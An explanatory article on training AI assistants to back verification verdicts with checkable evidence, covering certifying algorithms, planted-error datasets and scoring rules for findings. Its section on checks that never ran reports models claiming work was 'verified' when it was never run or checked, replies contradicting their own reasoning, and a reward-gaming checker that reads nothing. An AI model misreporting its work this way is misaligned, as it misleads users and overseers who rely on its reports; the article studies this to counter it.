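# Training AI assistants to return checkable evidence when asked to verify something

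## Why a bare yes or no is a poor answer to a request to check something

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to check whether a claim is true, a proof holds, a program works, or two documents agree. The assistant can reply with only a yes or no, or it can return something the person can inspect, such as a list of faults and their locations. Developers can train assistants to return such evidence. Whether the training is worth the effort depends on how much work a plain yes or no leaves for the person.

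Suppose a tenant and a landlord agree on new terms by email, and the landlord then sends a twelve-page lease. The tenant gives an assistant the emails and the lease and asks whether they match. This is a *verification request*, a request to check something that already exists. The assistant's conclusion, here "no, they do not match", is the *verdict*. If the assistant adds that clause 7 sets a notice period of 90 days but the email of 3 March says 60, the tenant can check this in a minute by opening both documents. The two passages are *checkable evidence*, which is material that comes with a verdict and lets someone test it without repeating the whole check. A *finding* is a single reported fault, with its location and the reason it is a fault.

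If a tenant asks an assistant whether a lease matches the terms agreed by email, the assistant can't support "Yes, they match" by pointing to a single clause. The tenant would want a list of the terms it checked (rent, deposit, notice and repairs), with the clause and email it compared for each, and a clear statement that it skipped the inventory at the back.

### What a verdict alone is worth

Suppose a checker is right 80% of the time, whether or not a document contains an error, and it checks 1,000 documents, 300 of which contain an error.

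| Verdict | Document has an error | Document is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Errors found" | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| "No errors" | 60 | 560 | 620 |

Of the 620 documents that pass, 60 (9.7%) still contain an error. Of the 380 that fail, 140 (37%) are false alarms. If each flagged document counts as one finding, *precision* (the share of reported findings that are real) is 240 out of 380, or 63%, and *recall* (the share of real faults that the checker reported) is 240 out of 300, or 80%.

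These shares move with the base rate, the proportion of documents that had an error to begin with. Write *p* for the base rate and *a* for the checker's accuracy. After "no errors", the chance that an error remains is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a],

and after "errors found" the chance of a false alarm is

(1 − p)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + pa].

Suppose the same checker, still 80% accurate, reviews a set of documents in which only 5% contain an error. A pass is now fairly safe, since only 1.3% of the passed documents contain an error, but 83% of the alarms are false.

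Someone who receives only "errors found" has to read the whole document, which is the job they wanted to hand over. More than a third of the time they will find no error, and they won't know whether the checker was wrong or they missed it. If the checker also gives a location, such as clause 7, they can identify a false alarm by reading that clause. A location doesn't help with the 60 bad documents that passed. To find those, someone would have to read all 620 that passed, unless a record shows which parts the checker didn't check.

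The table also overstates how well the checker performs. It counts a verdict as right whenever the document contains an error, even if the checker flagged a correct sentence and missed the wrong one. A checker that always answers "no errors" without opening any documents is right on 700 of the 1,000. Its accuracy is 70%, only ten points below that of the checker that read them, but its recall is zero.

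That last case matters for reinforcement learning, a common way of training language models in which the model tries things and the training process adjusts it to increase a number, the *reward*. *Outcome supervision* rewards only the final answer or verdict, so the checker that reads nothing would get 70% of the available reward on these documents. *Process supervision*, which researchers developed largely on mathematics problems, rewards the individual steps that lead to the answer. Those steps need a scorer, often a *judge model*, which is a language model that scores another model's output.

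### Programs that prove their answers

Computer scientists encountered the problem with bare verdicts long before chatbots existed. In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a library of standard algorithms, added a program that tests whether a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. They tried the program on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent two of the developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, with a drawing of it that had no crossing lines. They took some days to find the bug.

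*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) presents this story as the origin of a design principle. The program supplied a layout of the graph as proof when it answered "planar", but it gave no proof when it answered "non-planar", and the wrong answers were of the second kind. Users had accepted the bare answer partly because the algorithm was well known to be correct, but the mistake was in the code. Mehlhorn and Näher decided that such a question "deserves more than a yes-no answer".

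A *certifying algorithm* takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, as an ordinary program does, but it also returns a witness *w*. A separate checker, which can be a short program or a person working by hand, accepts the three only if *w* proves that *y* is the right answer for *x*, so the user does not have to trust the algorithm or even understand it.

The standard teaching example is two-colouring, the problem of deciding whether every point of a graph can be coloured red or blue so that each line joins a red point to a blue one. If the answer is yes, the witness is the colouring, which the user can check line by line. If the answer is no, the witness is an odd cycle, a ring with an odd number of points. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) uses a ring of five to show why. If the first point is red, the next must be blue, then red, blue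 and red, so the fifth point is the same colour as the first, which is next to it. A graph that contains such a ring therefore can't be two-coloured.

The program needs very little extra work to find one or the other. It paints some point red and gives its neighbours the opposite colour, then their neighbours, noting each time which point passed the colour on. When it has painted everything, it looks at each line. If every line has a red end and a blue end, the colouring is the answer. If some line has two ends of the same colour, the program traces both ends back to the starting point. The two trails are either both even in length or both odd, so together they are even, and the offending line makes the total odd. (Any stretch that the trails share drops out in pairs.)

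To check the witness, the user only needs to see that a graph containing an odd ring can't be two-coloured, which takes a moment. The user can ignore the converse, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd ring, which guarantees that the program can always return a witness when no two-colouring exists.

McConnell and colleagues go further. They believe the single bit from an ordinary program tells the user nothing about the graph. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a pass in the documents example lowered the chance of an error from 30% to 9.7%. But that calculation relied on knowing that the assistant was right 80% of the time. A tenant with one lease doesn't know how often the assistant is right about leases, and so can't tell how much weight to give its verdict.

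Evidence of this kind can be slow to produce and hard to check. The first planarity test that could prove both of its answers took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while the uncertified test took time proportional to the size. Mehlhorn and Näher later devised a faster method. The obvious witness is a finished drawing, but checking quickly that none of its lines cross is harder than it sounds. For a connected graph, the program instead returns the order of the lines around each point, and the checker traces out the regions and tests that points plus regions equal lines plus two. Checkers can also contain errors. Alkassar and colleagues point out that a published LEDA checker for a pairing problem lacked a test it needed. The checker was short enough for them to rewrite and prove correct, which was not feasible for the large program it checked.

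A deeper limit is that some answers have no short proof. The simplest example in the survey by McConnell and colleagues is searching a text for a phrase. If the phrase is there, its position proves it. If it is not, the proof is a list giving one mismatched character for every place where the phrase could have started. For a text of *n* characters and a phrase of *m*, the list has *n* − *m* + 1 entries, which a program can easily check but a person will not. The gap can be much wider when the question is whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. A setting that works is a short proof of yes, but a proof of no by the usual method of deriving a contradiction may be exponentially long, even though each step is easy to check.

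For most verification requests, an error is easier to prove than the absence of errors. One clause that contradicts the emails proves that the lease and the emails disagree, and one failing input proves that a program is faulty, while "no errors" is a claim about every clause or every input. For many requests, neither answer can be strictly proved. For example, a small checker can't determine whether a clause is fair to the tenant. In such cases, evidence shortens the reader's work but leaves the judgment to the reader.

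### Checks that never ran

A certifying program that skipped its work would have no valid witness to return, but an assistant can write "verified" without checking anything, and the reader can't tell from the word alone. Two developers reported such cases in the summer of 2026 in their system cards, the documents they publish about testing a new model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes summaries from an automated monitor that watched the company's staff use GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model. In one summary, the model edited an internal research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When challenged, it found that the script directly assigned the value needed for the draft and that the integral had never produced that value.

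OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, then labelled the results automatically. Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. However, the labelling relied on the model's written reasoning, which the same system card shows can be misleading. In tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning often included a plan to disclose the failure, but its final reply could still present unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed those cases.

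Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one underlying model, gives counts of false and unverified claims by the model. The company sampled 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version by its own staff and had Claude look through the transcripts for clear problems. In 16 uses the model reported work as done or verified when it was not. In 41 it stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 3 it invented details. These figures are rough because a model did the sorting. The 16 uses are under 2% of the sample, but the sample includes uses in which the model never claimed to have checked anything, so the rate among replies that did make such a claim is probably higher. A person who reads "verified" can't tell from the word alone whether the claim is true.

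In one case, a user asked a model to rebuild a workflow for a revenue report. The model ran several checks on the code without executing it and told the user that it was "verified end-to-end", but the workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. The reply also listed the checks, so a reader who relied on that list instead of the verdict could have seen that the model had never run the code.

In a similar case, the model was monitoring a software release and reported it as healthy, citing a count of zero for one type of error. But about 77,000 errors of another type were accumulating under different names, and once the incident was known, the model's first estimate of its size was too low by a factor of 20. The count of zero was correct, and a reader who knew that other error types existed could have asked about them.

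The third case had no such clue. While helping to look for flaws in a system that stores passwords and access keys, the model reported a security problem in which one customer's requests might go through with another customer's keys. The user asked whether there was any actual proof. The model checked the test session and found no events, because it had opened the session and done nothing in it. It later said, "we never looked". Even a detailed write-up was no help here, and only the session record, which the model's tools had kept independently of what the model wrote, could settle the question.

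### Reviews with little in them

Those cases come from two companies' internal use. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) gives a wider view of what AI reviewers return. It examines the instruction files that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project. These files, with names like AGENTS.md, are written in ordinary prose, and an agent acts on whatever they contain. No compiler or test suite can check whether a rule in such a file is true, current or needed, so review is the only safeguard.

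The researchers collected 2,870 proposed changes to these files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's work. AI reviewers had left comments on the files, and 39.5% of these were walkthroughs, which summarized the changes without evaluating them. Approvals such as "looks good to me" made up 18.9% of the comments from human reviewers.

Yang and colleagues gathered the concerns that human reviewers had raised and confirmed them against the project, the discussion and the author's later edits. They then ran three AI reviewers on 446 of the changes, with access to the full repository. A concern counted as found only if a human judge could quote the passage of the AI review that raised it. Out of 1,912 concerns, Codex found 25 (1.3%), Claude Code 62 (3.2%) and OpenCode 75 (3.9%). Together, the three found 6.9%.

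Codex came last, and the researchers attributed this to low effort: 141 of its 446 reviews (32%) were single-sentence dismissals of under 600 characters that never engaged with the instructions. A maintainer who received one of these bare verdicts could not tell whether the review had been careful. The other two products, however, wrote full, specific reviews and hardly did better. A longer review gives the reader more to test, but the reviewer may still have missed the faults.

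These numbers warrant some caution because the study ran each product only once and measured recall, not precision, so a reviewer got no credit for a valid point that no human had made. Reviewers of ordinary code do far better; the paper cites recall of 20–32% for single tools on one benchmark. The largest group of misses involved content missing from the file, such as a command or a prerequisite. Of the 1,912 concerns, 648 were of this kind, and the best of the three products found 27 of them. A missing rule has no line number, so a reviewer has to know what should have been there to report it.

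Sometimes a review endorsed an error rather than just missing it. One instruction file for Microsoft's Azure software referred to an old folder called "services" that did not exist. A human reviewer flagged the passage, but OpenCode listed it among the file's strengths, under "Correct folder structure". This was a bad mistake, but anybody with the repository open could catch it by looking for the folder. A one-line approval would have been just as wrong and would have given the maintainer no specific claim to check.

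## Choosing what evidence to return for each kind of check

The false praise for the Azure file's folder structure was easy to catch because a maintainer could look for that structure. The evidence an assistant should return depends on what it checked, but it should usually be the smallest piece that lets the reader test the verdict.

### The smallest useful evidence

When an assistant checks a claim against sources, the reader needs a quotation, its location, and a statement of whether it supports or contradicts the claim. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 to move into healthcare. One sentence in the source might prove the purchases but not the reason for them, so the assistant should quote evidence for each part. A quotation can also be too short. "He served as its CEO" proves little unless the reader knows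 who "he" is and which company "its" refers to.

If the sources don't support a claim, the reader needs to know whether they contradict it or never mention it. An editor would correct a contradicted claim but look for another source for an unmentioned one. VeriTrail, the checking system in the paper, gives both kinds of claim the verdict "Not Fully Supported".

When two documents should agree, the best evidence is a table of differences that gives the wording in each document and where to find it. The same approach works for two parts of one document. A user reading Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview noticed an odd plot on page 97. The caption was "Dishonesty rate", and the new model had the highest score, 80.0%, but the title and surrounding text suggested that the plot showed honesty. The user uploaded the file to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked only whether the plots had any issues.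 Opus 4.6 flagged this plot first, and also flagged a plot of hallucination rates (how often models make things up) that seemed to have the same fault. Anyone can confirm the conflict by comparing the caption with the title on that page, but finding out which label is wrong requires the underlying data. This is a single case, and the user had spotted the first plot before asking.

The best evidence that a program is wrong is usually a *counterexample*, a specific input that makes it fail. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a function that should find the smallest number in a list. The function starts with 0 as the smallest number so far and replaces it whenever it meets a smaller one. In the sample reply that OpenAI approves of, the assistant warns that the result may be wrong if all the numbers are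 positive. A concrete input would be even better evidence. Given the list 3, 5, the function returns 0 instead of 3, which the reader can confirm in seconds by running it or work out by hand. The output of a failing test is just as useful, as long as the reader agrees with the result that the test expects.

In a derivation, the assistant should point to the first wrong step and explain why it fails. Later steps often inherit the mistake, and a list of all of them would bury it. An old trick proof shows why the explanation matters. Let *a* = *b*, with neither equal to zero. Then:

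1. a² = ab
2. a² − b² = ab − b²
3. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
4. a + b = b
5. 2b = b
6. 2 = 1

Saying only that line 4 is wrong might not convince anyone, since dividing both sides by the same thing is normally fine. The assistant has to add that this step divides by *a* − *b*, which is zero. It can also suggest setting *a* and *b* to 1, which turns line 3 into 0 = 0 but line 4 into 2 = 1.

A search that finds nothing leaves no passage to quote. Suppose a flat owner asks whether the minutes of the building's monthly meetings in 2024 and 2025 ever mention replacing the lift. A "no" should come with a *record of what was examined*, which lists the items the assistant checked, the test it applied to each, and anything it left unchecked. Here the assistant might report that it searched 22 sets of minutes for "lift", "elevator" and "shaft", that the March 2025 minutes were not in the folder, and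 that the June 2025 minutes were scans it could not read. This doesn't prove that the lift never came up, but it lets the owner look for what the search missed. They can ask a neighbour for the March minutes and read the June ones themselves. They may also remember that the managing agent always writes "vertical transport", which the assistant didn't search for.

### Forty invoices and a ledger

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant whether 40 invoices, numbered 2001 to 2040, match the ledger, and three of them do not. As a rough estimate, it takes half a minute to find an invoice and its ledger row and compare the two. A bare verdict would be:

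> No. Three of the invoices do not match the ledger.

The bookkeeper has to compare all 40, which takes 20 minutes, and may still miss three errors. One is an invoice that somebody entered twice, on rows 19 and 40. Someone checking the pile in order would see a correct entry on row 19 and move on. Another invoice is missing from the ledger, so there are still 40 rows and a count would show nothing wrong.

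A longer reply can be nearly as unhelpful:

> I checked all 40 invoices against the ledger, paying particular attention to the totals because swapped digits are a common error. Most entries were consistent, but I found three discrepancies you may wish to review. One amount appears to have swapped digits, one entry seems to be a duplicate, and one invoice may not have been recorded. I double-checked these findings and am confident in them. Overall, the records are in good order.

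This reply takes about half a minute to read and helps a bit. The bookkeeper can sort the ledger by invoice number and find the duplicate and the gap in perhaps two minutes. To find the swapped digits, they still have to compare totals one at a time, which would take ten minutes on average because they would get about halfway through the pile before finding them. That makes 12 or 13 minutes in all. Much of the reply is about how careful the assistant was, which the bookkeeper can't test.

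A good reply would open with "Three of the 40 invoices do not match the ledger" and continue with a table:

| Invoice | Total on invoice | Ledger entry | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $1,480.00 | $1,840.00 (row 7) | Ledger is $360.00 higher; digits possibly swapped |
| 2019 | $615.00 | $615.00 (rows 19 and 40) | Entered twice |
| 2033 | $2,250.00 | None | Missing from ledger |

Below it would come the record of what the assistant examined:

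> I compared the number, supplier and total of all 40 invoices with the ledger. I did not compare dates or tax codes. The scan of invoice 2028 is blurred, and I read its total as $310.00. The invoices add up to $48,310.00 and the ledger to $47,035.00.

The bookkeeper needs about three minutes instead of 20: one to read this, one and a half to check the three rows, and half a minute to look at the blurred scan.

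Those three minutes of checking cover the three findings, but not the assistant's claim that the other 37 invoices match. If the assistant missed one error among the 37, a random spot-check of five has only a 14% chance of including it. Comparing the two totals is a much better test. If the table is complete, the first two rows should make the ledger total $360 and $615 too high, and the third should make it $2,250 too low, leaving it $1,275 too low overall. The totals do differ by $1,275. If the bookkeeper can get both totals without relying on the assistant, this one subtraction tests all 40 amounts. It would miss only errors that cancel out and errors in something other than the amounts, such as the supplier's name.

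### Why written reasoning may not be evidence

An assistant's account of its reasoning is not reliable evidence for its verdict, because the account may be *unfaithful*, meaning that it does not describe how the model reached the verdict. An assistant could look at the first ten invoices, guess the rest, and write that it had compared all 40. A model's final reply may also not match its reasoning, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. Most users could not compare the two. Under the 2025 Spec, OpenAI kept some models' reasoning hidden from users, except perhaps in summary.

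Some evidence, such as the witness from a certifying algorithm, can be checked without knowing how it was produced. Similarly, if a lease sets a notice period of 90 days and the agreed period was 60, the mismatch is real however the assistant found it. But "I compared all 40 invoices" is a claim about the process, so the reader needs something other than the assistant's word to test it, such as a log from the tool that opened the files.

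Reasoning can also be faithful and still contain nothing to test. For example, "I weighed the clause against the parties' apparent intentions and found it consistent" may describe exactly what the model did, but the reader can't check it. By contrast, one sample reply in the 2025 Spec solves *x* + *y* = 7 and *x* − *y* = 1 as *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, and then states that substituting these values gives 4 + 2 = 7. This reasoning works as evidence because any reader can see that the sum is wrong. The assistant in the sample also notices the error and starts again.

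### Tracing evidence through several steps

Evidence is harder to give when an assistant works in stages. To summarize a long book, for example, it may summarize each part, then summarize those summaries, and so on. A false statement in the final summary could have entered at any stage. Checking the final summary against the book would reveal the error but not which stage introduced it.

Metropolitansky and Larson built VeriTrail for this problem. It treats each piece of source text and each intermediate summary as a point in a graph, with links showing which texts were used to produce which. It then splits the final text into separate factual claims and traces each one back through the graph.

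For each claim, VeriTrail starts with the texts the model used directly to write the final version. Ordinary software gives every sentence in them an ID, and a language model returns the IDs of the sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false. VeriTrail discards any ID that doesn't exist and looks up the rest, so the model can't invent a quotation. The model also writes a summary of the evidence, which has no such protection. A model then gives an interim verdict of "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive", and VeriTrail repeats the process with the texts used to write the ones it has just examined.

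In one worked example from VeriTrail, the evidence trail is sentence 2 of text 10, sentence 16 of text 8 and sentence 81 of text 4. The claim still had support at text 8, a second-stage summary, but not one step further back, so the error probably entered when the model wrote text 8. A reader can test this by comparing two sentences, and a developer learns which stage to fix. If every interim verdict is "Inconclusive", VeriTrail can't identify the stage where the error entered.

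VeriTrail also shows how much a "nothing found" verdict depends on how far the search went. If it finds no relevant sentences in a round, the interim verdict is "Not Fully Supported". It then widens the search to the texts used to produce everything it examined in that round, in case it missed a supporting sentence. But it stops after a set number of consecutive "Not Fully Supported" verdicts. The same final verdict can therefore mean that VeriTrail searched the original source and found nothing, or that it stopped before reaching that source. A reader can tell which happened from the interim verdicts and the trail.

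The researchers tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and on 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. It detected unsupported claims better than the methods they compared it with. To label the news claims, human annotators started with the nine or ten articles linked to each story. For 13% of the claims, these were not enough and someone had to consult other articles, so a search of only the linked articles could easily have reported "no support" for a supported claim. The argument for showing people the trail is that a few selected sentences take much less effort to read than full passages.

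### When a short verdict is better

If someone asks whether "accommodate" has two *m*s, "yes" is enough. They can see the word, and reading a dictionary quotation would take longer than the check. A bare answer is also enough when a mistake would do almost no harm.

A rough calculation helps with the cases in between. For a reader who would otherwise simply accept the verdict, let *e* be the chance that it is wrong, *c* the chance that the evidence would reveal this, *L* the time that an unnoticed mistake would cost, and *t* the time it takes to read the evidence. The evidence is worth reading when

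e × c × L > t.

If the verdict is wrong 5% of the time, the evidence exposes four out of five mistakes, and each missed mistake wastes an hour, reading the evidence saves an average of 2.4 minutes. It is therefore worth reading if it takes one minute, but not if it takes three. An assistant that attaches a table to everything will often take up more of its readers' time than it saves, and they may learn to skip the tables, including the ones that matter. Evidence also takes computing time to produce. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warns against redundant text because it wastes users' time and developers' money.

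An assistant deciding what evidence to leave out rarely knows how serious a mistake would be. The bookkeeper may be tidying old files or about to file a tax return. One compromise is to give the verdict and main findings, then offer the rest. The 2025 Spec recommended something similar for extensive side effects of an assistant's advice or actions, with the key points up front and "a more detailed audit trail upon request".

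Some people ask for a one-word answer, and some replies go to a program that can't handle anything longer. The 2025 Spec told models to give their best answer within the requested format, and to break the format only if a higher-level instruction left no other way. That works when the check is complete. But if the assistant could open only 20 of the 40 invoices, answering "yes" to "do they all match?" would hide from the bookkeeper that the other 20 weren't checked. "Unknown" would be an honest one-word answer, but a short sentence about the unopened files would be better if the format allows it.

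### Whether to put the verdict first

A reader usually wants the verdict first, because it shows what the evidence is for. The 2025 Spec illustrates this with an estimate of the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The preferred reply gives the figure, about 100, and then the assumptions behind it. A reply that works through the assumptions first has "minor issues", and one that gives only the figure counts as a violation.

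The argument against putting the verdict first is that a language model writes its reply from beginning to end. If it hasn't reasoned beforehand, it gives the verdict before doing the check, and the rest of the reply may be a defence of a guess. OpenAI allowed for this in the 2025 Spec. On hard problems, a model that could not reason in a hidden message before replying was supposed to prioritize avoiding errors over answering directly.

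The order of the work and the order of the reply can differ, though. An assistant that can reason or use tools before replying should finish comparing the invoices before it writes "three do not match" at the top. If it can't do either first, it should put the verdict last. In either case, the opening line should be no more definite than the check supports. "Three do not match, and one scan is hard to read" is better than "three do not match" with the scan mentioned only at the bottom, and the sample reply above would improve with that change.

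### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI replaced the 2025 Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values behind the new version: models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Supporting human agency involves helping people understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes doing work that people can rely on.

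OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and now wants style to follow people's preferences. The piano-tuner example and the warning about redundant text came from the old style section, so they show what OpenAI wanted in 2025 but may not reflect its current policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules in the new version are defaults that users and developers can change.

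We have to infer how this applies to a verification request. A model that is truthful about its actions should admit which invoices it skipped. A model that helps people understand and decide should list the three mismatches so that the bookkeeper can judge each one. OpenAI also wants its models to look beyond the literal wording of an instruction, and someone who asks "do these match?" almost certainly wants to know which ones don't. But if style follows the user's preference, a user who asks for one word should normally get one. OpenAI's definitions of these values don't specify quotations, locations or records of what was checked, so a developer who wants those would have to train for them directly.

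One new section of the Model Spec is more relevant here. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it says the model should make its actions legible and flag any sign that human oversight has failed. The section is about people's ability to supervise and correct the model, so applying it to a bookkeeper with a ledger is again an inference. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that only practical use can show how well they follow it.

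Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Under the constitution's approach, an assistant would return evidence because a conscientious person would. Such a person would presumably also admit to having skipped half of the invoices, but that too is an inference, and it doesn't determine which columns to put in the table.

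## Building cases with known errors and deciding how many findings to report

To train an assistant to report faults, a developer needs examples with known faults. Without them, someone has to investigate every finding to learn whether it is real, and nobody can count the faults the assistant missed. Developers therefore often use *planted errors*, faults that a person or a model inserts and records.

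### CriticGPT's inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviewed ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code ChatGPT had written, then explained the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find.

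Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the overall ratings and used its predictions as the reward for CriticGPT.

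The planted bugs made the critiques easier to rate. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, and the researchers suspect weaker agreement among contractors was the cause. Rating a critique without a known bug is hard work, since the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a review of their own.

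Longer critiques were more likely to catch the planted bug, but they also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. OpenAI handled this with a search at the time of use. The system produced 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + k × number of passages criticized.

A larger *k* gives a more complete critique but also more false claims, so OpenAI could adjust the balance between the two by changing *k*, without retraining the model. The researchers did not know which balance would help human raters most.

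The bugs that contractors planted were more severe and harder to spot than the natural bugs that raters had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. The training still carried over to the natural bugs to some extent. On these, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

### What each case should contain

In the lease example, a developer could start with a lease that matches the emails and change the notice period in clause 7 from 60 days to 90. The record should give the clause, the original and altered wording, why the change is a fault, and how serious it is. It should also list any other passage that conflicts with the change. If a schedule at the back still gives 60 days, an assistant that points out the conflict has also found the planted error.

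In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated this for scientific papers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list the main claims of 623 machine-learning papers and then rewrite passages to undermine one claim at a time. GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors and Gemini 4,025. The researchers removed invalid and obvious errors, then had a fresh copy of the same model look for each remaining error and discarded those it found. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's survived. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers with one error each.

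Three researchers read a sample of 59 planted errors from each model and judged 97% of GPT-5's and 90% of Gemini's to be real scientific errors. The rest only restated an assumption or limitation that the paper already had. A checker trained on the latter kind would earn reward for calling a fair simplification a fault, so people need to check a sample of the planted errors before training starts.

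The set also needs items without errors, or the assistant may learn that there is always something to find. Every paper in FLAWS contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model raises false alarms about sound papers. A developer who trains on an even mix of faulty and clean items should expect a larger share of the assistant's alarms to be false in normal use, because errors are rarer there.

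An alternative is to collect errors that people really made. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a system that searches a project's history for the change that introduced a bug and the change that fixed it. Agents rebuild the old software so that the bug can be reproduced, and human reviewers help add its root cause and a tested repair. The evaluation used 83 such cases. These bugs are natural, but the method only finds ones that somebody eventually noticed.

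### Matching findings to known errors

An assistant won't describe a planted error in the same words as the developer's record, so the developer needs a rule for deciding whether a finding matches the error. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) gives such a rule in full. The study used ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean and written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model planted five errors in each, 150 in total, and recorded each one's location, original and altered text, type, severity, description and correct answer.

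A program compares each finding with every planted error in the same item and adds up points:

- 3 points if the finding gives the same line number as the error, or 1 point if it is within five lines
- 4 points multiplied by the share of the error's keywords that appear in the finding
- 1 point if the finding gives the same type of error.

The finding counts as a match for the error with the highest score, if that score is at least 2. A review can get credit for each error only once, and any finding without a match counts as a false alarm.

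Suppose line 12 of a program divides a week's sales by 7 even when the shop was open for fewer days. The rule would score four possible findings like this:

| Finding | Location | Keywords | Type | Total | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 12 divides by 7 even if there are fewer days | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Line 12 has an unclear variable name | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Line 15 may crash on an empty file (same type) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
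| The mean is too low in short weeks (no line given) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

The remark about the variable name gets credit for its location alone, a weakness that Song acknowledges. The remark about line 15 also gets credit, although it is about something else, while a correct finding in different words gets none. Rejecting findings for their wording may have affected the results, because in one run 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English but the keywords were in Korean.

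With this rule, one review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews matched 64. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the pair used two different models. A single GPT-5.4 review also matched 64 errors, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. Song did not check the matches by hand.

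The rule also counts a real fault as a false alarm if nobody planted it, which can distort precision badly. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this with ordinary code reviews. The study started with 391 issues that human reviewers had raised in 200 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a software project. Six models then looked for more, and after 80 engineers checked the results, the list grew to 1,505 issues. A reviewer that reported exactly those 1,505 would have had a precision of 26% against the original list.

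The same thing happens when tests supply the answer key. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 fixes to Django, a framework for building websites. Strict tests and a later check of the labels classified 55 of the fixes as wrong and 35 as correct. Across three effort settings, the models rejected correct fixes 27 times, but in 24 of those reviews the main complaint described a real defect, usually one that the project's official fix also had. The models rejected wrong fixes 205 times and named the defect behind the label in 146 of those reviews. Scoring only the verdict would have given full credit for all 205. Language models sorted these reviews and no person checked their work, so the counts are approximate.

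A stricter rule can at least prevent a finding from earning credit just for naming the right location. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) accepted a match automatically only if the file, the lines and the type of problem all agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 decided the unclear cases and could give half credit. A person or another model still has to examine the leftover findings to identify faults that weren't planted. Even people don't always agree on what counts as a match. In FLAWS, two annotators disagreed in 32 of 285 cases about whether a model had found the planted error.

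### Checking the repaired version

A developer who plants an error also has the correct version, and can test the assistant on both. Suppose the developer changes the notice period in clause 7 of a contract from 60 days to 90. If the assistant flags the clause in both versions, it probably wasn't reacting to the error. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar and translation benchmark, recommends this test to people who write its example sentences.

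Scoring cases in pairs also prevents an assistant from earning credit by always reporting errors. In a set of 100 faulty leases and their 100 repaired versions, an assistant that always answers "errors found" is right about half the leases, but it earns no credit if it has to be right about both versions.

Song, Haque and colleagues (2027), in *CIVER*, a paper for a 2027 conference by a different Song, use such pairs to train a model that judges findings. CIVER takes one finding from an AI code reviewer and scores how likely it is to be valid. It scores the same finding again after a repair of the claimed defect, and once more after an unrelated edit. Part of the training penalty is

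max(0, m + s(repaired) − s(faulty)),

where *s* is the score and *m* is a margin that the developers choose. This penalty disappears only if the repair lowers the score by at least *m*. A separate penalty, |s(unrelated edit) − s(faulty)|, grows when the score changes after an edit that has nothing to do with the defect. Without it, a model could learn to lower its score after any edit at all.

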